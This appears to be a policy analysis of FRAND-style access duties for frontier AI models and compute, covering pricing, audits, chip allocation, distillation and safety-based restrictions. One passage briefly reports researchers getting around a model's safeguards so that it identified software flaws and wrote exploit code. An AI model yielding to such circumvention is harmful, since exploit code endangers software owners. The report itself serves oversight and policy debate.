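The left side is what the provider gains from users who respond to the difference in quality. The right side is the API revenue it loses when worse service discourages rivals. With these values, the left side is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.058, and the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.042, so the provider gains more than it loses by degrading rivals' service.

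Besanson calculates the quality gap by dividing the difference between the two sides by γ, which measures how steeply the cost of serving customers rises with quality. If γ is 0.0574, the provider's application gets a quality of 0.88 and its rivals get 0.60, a gap of about 0.28. If rivals can leave more easily, so that η doubles to 1, and market shares stay fixed, the provider's best choice is to raise the rivals' quality to about 0.87, which leaves a gap of only 0.005.

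A cap on the API price, by contrast, strengthens the provider's motive to degrade its rivals' quality. If a regulator halved the price p to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the provider would cut the rivals' quality to about 0.41 and the gap would widen to 0.47. Each rival would bring in less API revenue, so the provider would lose less by driving it away. A lower price would also attract some new developers, but the motive to degrade would still grow unless their fees made up for the lost revenue. A regulator that controls the price therefore has to control quality as well.

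The model is more useful for the direction of these effects than for their size. It has only one supplier, so η has to cover rivals that close down, switch suppliers or split their requests between several. Besanson sets η and γ by judgment. The published results are also inconsistent with the formula. The paper reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, but the formula cannot give more than about 0.08 with the paper's own inputs, which include 20 rivals and a γ of 1.

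### What counts as the same service

A patent licence covers technology described in a published standard that both sides can read. But an AI provider can change the model behind an API from month to month, so a fixed specification would soon be out of date. The practical benchmark is what the provider's own products receive at the same time.

Besanson proposes an audit on this basis. The auditor would send identical requests through the provider's consumer product and its API, at the same time of day and over several months, allowing for region, price tier and volume. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating if the slowest response times or the share of requests refused differ by more than 15% between the two throughout a seven-day window without a documented reason.

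A provider's own application may legitimately be faster because it runs in the same data centre as the model, or better because it adds a search tool. The auditor has to decide in advance which of these advantages to exclude from the comparison. Regular testing also has to begin before there is a dispute. In early 2026 developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in workloads could have produced the same public evidence.

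Tests of speed and errors would also fail to detect when a provider substitutes a different model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had at first given a less capable model to people using Fable 5 to build their own AI. After researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Even if the restriction was justified, a customer cannot check that it is getting equal service without knowing which model answered its request.

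### What a reasonable price would be

Equal prices are easier to check for models than for patents because providers publish API price lists, although large customers may negotiate discounts. It is much harder to decide whether the overall price level is reasonable. The EU's cost-based formula for search data relies on Google earning back its investment elsewhere, but many model developers depend on selling access. By Besanson's figures, enterprise and API customers brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, so a price close to the cost of serving them would leave little to pay for training.

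Vipra and Korinek considered caps based on cost or on the developer's rate of return, and warned that a regulator may not know the true costs or the right return. Costs also change quickly. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service through which developers reach many models, the average price per token (the small unit of text providers charge for) fell by 23.2% in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). If setting a model's price took as long as setting the price of Google's search data, the price would be out of date by the time it took effect.

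A regulator could instead ask whether the provider's own application would still make a profit if it paid the API price. Competition authorities have used this kind of test in telecoms. It would be relevant to a change Anthropic made in May 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic let subscribers use outside agent tools again but put that use on a separate credit meter. Software agents can use far more computing power than people do, which may justify a separate charge. Under a FRAND duty, Anthropic would have to show that outside tools cost more to serve than Claude Code does for the same work.

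### How to share scarce chips

Unlike a patent owner, a cloud provider can run out of chips and then has to make some customers wait. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would prohibit a provider from favouring its affiliates when capacity is limited. Affiliates include its own products, its investors, companies it has invested in and its partners.

Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2025 US Federal Trade Commission report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It found that a large cloud provider had given a startup lower priority for its leading chips in order to serve a partner that was a big model developer. They also cite Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), which says this conflict of interest is widespread because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and run major applications. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that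 Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, has raised the same concern about cloud providers that give their own AI products preferential access to compute.

The draft may not cover the case in the Federal Trade Commission's report. The draft applies to companies that offer foundation models, and to the computing resources they use to make those models available. A startup that rents chips to train its own model could fall outside it, and so could a cloud company that only rents out chips. If the EU designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, that would not fill this gap, because designation would not impose a FRAND duty. A rule for compute would therefore have to cover chip rental explicitly.

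A ban on favouritism also doesn't settle who should get chips when supply is short. Cutting every customer's allocation by the same percentage is easy to audit, but it rewards those who ordered more than they needed. Selling to the highest bidder or serving the earliest bookings first would apply the same rule to everyone but still favour the largest developers, which can pay more and commit years ahead.

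Whichever method a provider uses to prioritise access, it could publish that method before a shortage and apply it to its own products too. The draft already requires providers to publish how they prioritise access. If Anthropic had published its method in 2025, Windsurf could have checked whether limited capacity explained how it was treated.

### Whether any one model is essential

The most serious objection to a FRAND duty is that customers can go elsewhere. ETSI treats a patent as essential only if avoiding it is technically impossible, and no AI model comes close to meeting that test. The alternatives have also improved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put September's best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price, and estimated the lag at about four months. Kitson reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the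 tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models limit what the leading labs can charge even without winning market share.

Consumers also switch readily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that the main AI services kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. Its estimates suggest that people see the services as increasingly close substitutes.

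None of this evidence directly measures how easily a business can replace the model inside its product. Egan and colleagues studied consumers, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. Developers who use a gateway have already made it easy to change models, so Vercel's customers probably switch more than most. Lambert, who compiles data on open models, calls the available measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) concludes that regulators who cannot measure market shares comprehensively have to look at the effects on competition instead.

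Besanson and Celani likewise do not require a model to be indispensable, only that the provider's conduct materially raises rivals' costs or weakens their products. Ramzanali and Rajan add that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has market power for a few months after a release. Windsurf's experience partly supports this. It could offer Gemini and more than one source of Claude, but some frustrated users still left for competitors. In markets such as coding tools, where users want the best model available, a company can lose customers because of a four-month lag.

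The late-2026 evidence is nonetheless strong enough to rule out a general duty on every model provider, which the *AI Neutrality* draft would create. In Besanson's model, easier switching raises η, and in the worked example this removed almost all of the quality gap. A duty is easier to justify where a regulator can show that a particular group of customers cannot switch without losing quality or rebuilding their products.

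Open-weight models weaken the case for a duty on compute less than the case for a duty on models, because running them still requires chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models, and the US Department of Justice is making inquiries. Bologa quotes civil society groups that fear developers could come to depend on chips instead of models.

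### The effect on investment

The other main objection is that companies will spend less on models and data centres if they have to share them on regulated terms. Besanson partly accepts this, arguing that a regulator should tolerate some departure from equal service if the profits from a provider's own applications help pay for its infrastructure. The paper suggests a tolerance of 10% to 15% but does not derive it from its model.

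Besanson's central estimate is that Neutral Inference would bring a net benefit of $40 billion to $55 billion a year. This does not answer the objection, because the estimate simply assumes that lost innovation would offset 10% to 20% of the gains. It also assumes that each user now loses $8 to $25 a year, a range based on judgment.

Lower prices can also discourage application developers from investing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyzes a market with one provider and two competing companies that adapt its model with their own data. Policies that push the two companies to compete on price help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, thinner margins lead the companies to invest too little in quality. In the study, policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers. The study does not cover caps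 on the price of access, but it gives another reason to regulate quality before price.

How much a FRAND duty would reduce investment depends on which part of it the regulator enforces. Under a rule against discrimination, a developer could still charge as much for its model as customers would pay, and would lose only the extra profit from putting rival applications at a disadvantage. Rivals would have more reason to improve their own products, because in Besanson's economic model better service from the developer raises the return on that work. Requiring a price close to the cost of serving customers would be far riskier, since it could take away the revenue that pays for training the next model.

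## Who could be refused, and who could enforce the rule?

A patent licence rarely puts third parties in danger, because the technology is already public and the licence only grants permission to use it. But access to a frontier model can help a customer break into other people's computers. A FRAND duty for models therefore has to let providers refuse some customers on safety grounds, but a provider could cite the same grounds to refuse a rival.

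### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would all pay the same published price per token.

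Under tiered access, selected customers get the most capable model while others get a weaker one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion makes sense for safety, but it favours large incumbents. A startup with a new security product would struggle to meet it, even though the startup might compete with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which had access from the start. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for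 one of three levels of access.

### Telling a safety restriction from a commercial one

Besanson proposes a way to tell whether a provider is restricting a model for safety or for profit. A regulator would first multiply the capability gap between the restricted model and the public one, as a share of the restricted model's score, by the share of paying customers that the provider excludes. If the result exceeds 0.2, the restriction needs justifying. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts the gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at 0.95, which gives 0.24 to 0.38. The excluded share should be higher, since the about 50 partners with access are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's 300,000 business customers, but the result exceeds 0.2 either way.

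The provider would then have to meet three conditions:

- It publishes its reasons before it starts enforcing the restriction.
- An audit of the partners confirms that they include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and that the provider has not left out competitors for commercial reasons.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them periodically.

Besanson concludes that Glasswing met these conditions in April, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and committed to a wider release once it had better safeguards. That conclusion is generous on the second condition, because Google and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, as are Amazon and Nvidia, while OpenAI, its closest rival, was not a named partner. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have audited the list. In June, the company said that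 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence that safety was the main reason. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as its new restricted version, Mythos 5, but has stronger safeguards. A company that mainly wanted to keep the capability from competitors would have had little reason to do this within about two months.

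A safety reason can also expire. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, withholding the model prevents less harm, so a regulator should require the provider to justify the restriction again.

### Exceptions a provider could abuse

The *AI Neutrality* draft, by Ramzanali and Rajan, instead lists the customers a provider need not serve: companies controlled by a foreign adversary, those on US sanctions or export-control lists, and those the government has identified as security or law enforcement risks. A provider would find these exceptions hard to abuse because the government draws up the lists. A provider also doesn't have to break another law or defy a court order to serve a customer.

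The last exception gives the provider much more discretion. It covers malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity and "security incidents", a term the draft does not define. A provider could treat a sudden rise in a rival's traffic as an attack, or respond to a minor breach by suspending the rival for months. The exception is also badly worded. Read literally, it means that the law does not require providers to protect against such activity, when it was presumably meant to let them do so.

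The draft would require providers to publish their policies on denying service, but not to explain a particular refusal. A safer version would require written reasons for the customer, a time limit on emergency suspensions, and proof from the provider if the customer appeals.

### Customers that may build a rival model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can reproduce some of a stronger model's abilities for much less than that model cost to train. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that distil their models in breach of their terms. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft.

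A patent owner bound by FRAND has to license its direct competitors. A similar duty that let AI providers refuse any potential rival would protect few of the companies that need it. But the price of API access is meant to cover only a customer's use of the model. A customer that distils the model also gets part of the value of the model's training, and if many customers did this, the developer would have to charge everyone more or spend less on the next model.

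The best solution is to restrict how customers use a model's outputs instead of who can buy access. A provider would have to serve a company that develops its own models, but it could forbid every customer to train a competing model on the outputs. The EU set a similar limit on Google's search data. In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly curtailed the use of Claude by xAI, a rival developer, through the coding tool Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the case as an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would have had to justify its treatment of xAI. It could have stopped xAI from training on Claude's outputs, but not from using Claude for ordinary programming.

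Enforcing the limit is difficult because legitimate use can look like distillation. A company might send thousands of similar requests to test its own product. To tell the difference, the provider has to inspect a competitor's traffic, which may reveal the competitor's plans. The *AI Neutrality* draft prohibits using such information to compete, but the competitor would have trouble proving that the provider had done so. An independent auditor could examine the records instead. If providers share information, a mistaken accusation by one could lead all three to cut off a customer. Each provider should therefore have to reach its own decision, based on evidence that the customer can challenge.

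### When a government forbids supply

In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier AI, including voluntary government access to new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners |
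| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off American customers too. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

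Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often.

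Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or circumstances changed. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

A FRAND promise would not have kept the models available to foreign customers, since a company cannot contract out of export controls. The *AI Neutrality* draft also exempts a provider that is obeying the law. But a FRAND rule could limit how far a provider goes beyond what the government orders. Anthropic cut off American customers only because it could not identify them, so a rule could require providers to be able to verify customers before an order arrives. That would have preserved service for some users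 in June, though they would have given up some privacy.

Secret criteria are harder to deal with. RUSI points out that the June executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first, whereas the EU's AI Act sets out regulators' powers of access in published law. Besanson's test requires a provider to publish its reasons for restricting a model, but a provider acting at a government's request may be unable to do so if the criteria are classified.

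When the evidence is not secret, an arbiter could use a common measure of risk to help judge whether a provider's refusal was proportionate. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first of these.

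### What SAIL shares

AI companies already have one membership body with common licensing terms, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech announced it in April 2026. By late April it had nine members. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, lists the other four as Block, Figma, eBay and TD Bank Group.

Members license one another's patents on foundation models and supporting software, including training software. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. The licence does not cover hardware, applications, user interfaces, field-specific uses of a model, or copyright.

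SAIL's terms are stricter than FRAND in one respect, because members cannot charge each other any royalties. But SAIL covers only patents, not access to models. Figma may use Anthropic's patented methods if it builds a foundation model, but it has no right to buy access to Claude or rent chips. Anthropic could refuse to serve another member without breaching the patent licence.

The members also gave up little. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports estimates that IBM owns about 60% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. Unlike providing access to a model, licensing these patents uses no computing power. SAIL shows that AI competitors can agree on common terms, but mainly where they give up little by sharing and each wants protection from lawsuits.

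### Access for middle powers

The June directive worried countries that depend on American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch". RUSI describes several attempts to reduce this dependence. The European Commission has proposed a package to expand Europe's AI infrastructure and open-source tools, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Latin America has a regional model called Latam-GPT, and Southeast Asia has one called SEA-LION.

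As RUSI describes them, these plans are meant to give countries their own models rather than a right to buy access to someone else's, and none proposes FRAND terms. RUSI recommends shared levels of access, published criteria and time limits on access. These would help establish who qualifies, but RUSI does not propose a way to set the price. Project Glasswing's expansion abroad does not guarantee access either, because Anthropic chooses the partners and the US government can still exclude them.

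Countries that build a model together could write FRAND terms into the founding agreement. Before paying, each would know what access its companies would get, and no member would yet control a finished model that the others needed. It would be much harder to negotiate the same terms with a developer that already has a leading model and many customers.

### What an enforceable rule would need

An alliance of AI developers could make FRAND access a condition of membership, but it would have to settle six matters in advance.

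| Element | A workable version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The developer's best generally available model, or a stated class of chip | Developers replace their models every few months |
| Trigger | A group of customers cannot easily switch, and the provider competes with them | The evidence goes out of date as alternatives improve |
| Eligible users | Any company in a member country that passes published identity and security checks | Governments can exclude companies for secret reasons |
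| Price | A price at which the provider's own application would still make a profit | The arbiter needs the provider's internal accounts |
| Arbiter | An independent panel that can order temporary access within days | The panel must be able to see confidential security evidence |
| Sanction | A penalty larger than the expected gain from refusing | Members may not want to punish a supplier they need |

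The penalty has to be larger when refusals are less likely to be detected. If a provider would gain $100 million by refusing a rival, and the panel identifies half of such refusals, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Expulsion deters refusals only if membership is worth that much to the provider. A vote of the members would be no more reliable than it is at ETSI. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that companies would limit themselves at all without government pressure, and note that voluntary schemes are often bad at uncovering violations.

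If Anthropic had belonged to such an alliance in June 2026, European members would still have lost Fable 5, and the panel could not have ordered Anthropic to break US law. Fining it for obeying would have discouraged other American companies from joining. The panel could have required refunds, help with moving to another supplier, and equal treatment once the government lifted its controls. Microsoft has gone slightly further, promising European cloud customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their service. But the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, probably too short a time for a lawsuit to have helped. To guarantee access, either the US government would have to join the agreement and accept limits on its export controls, or members would have to hold a substitute model that no foreign government could switch off.

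A different problem is that a leading developer may never join. It would have to open its best model to competitors in return for access to weaker models, many of which it could already buy. OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined SAIL when Scherer reported on it in April, although it requires much less of its members than a FRAND alliance would. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several top companies want to keep their tools proprietary to protect their lead. A FRAND alliance could therefore attract mostly developers whose models nobody urgently needs.

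The alliance could make membership more valuable by including suppliers of compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on large cloud companies. Members could then reserve some of their chips for developers that accept the rule. But the cloud companies sell their own models too, and an agreement among them to withhold chips from a rival could break competition law. Governments can apply pressure more safely by making FRAND terms a condition of public contracts or imposing them by law on any developer that sells in their market. A developer that refused would lose those customers.
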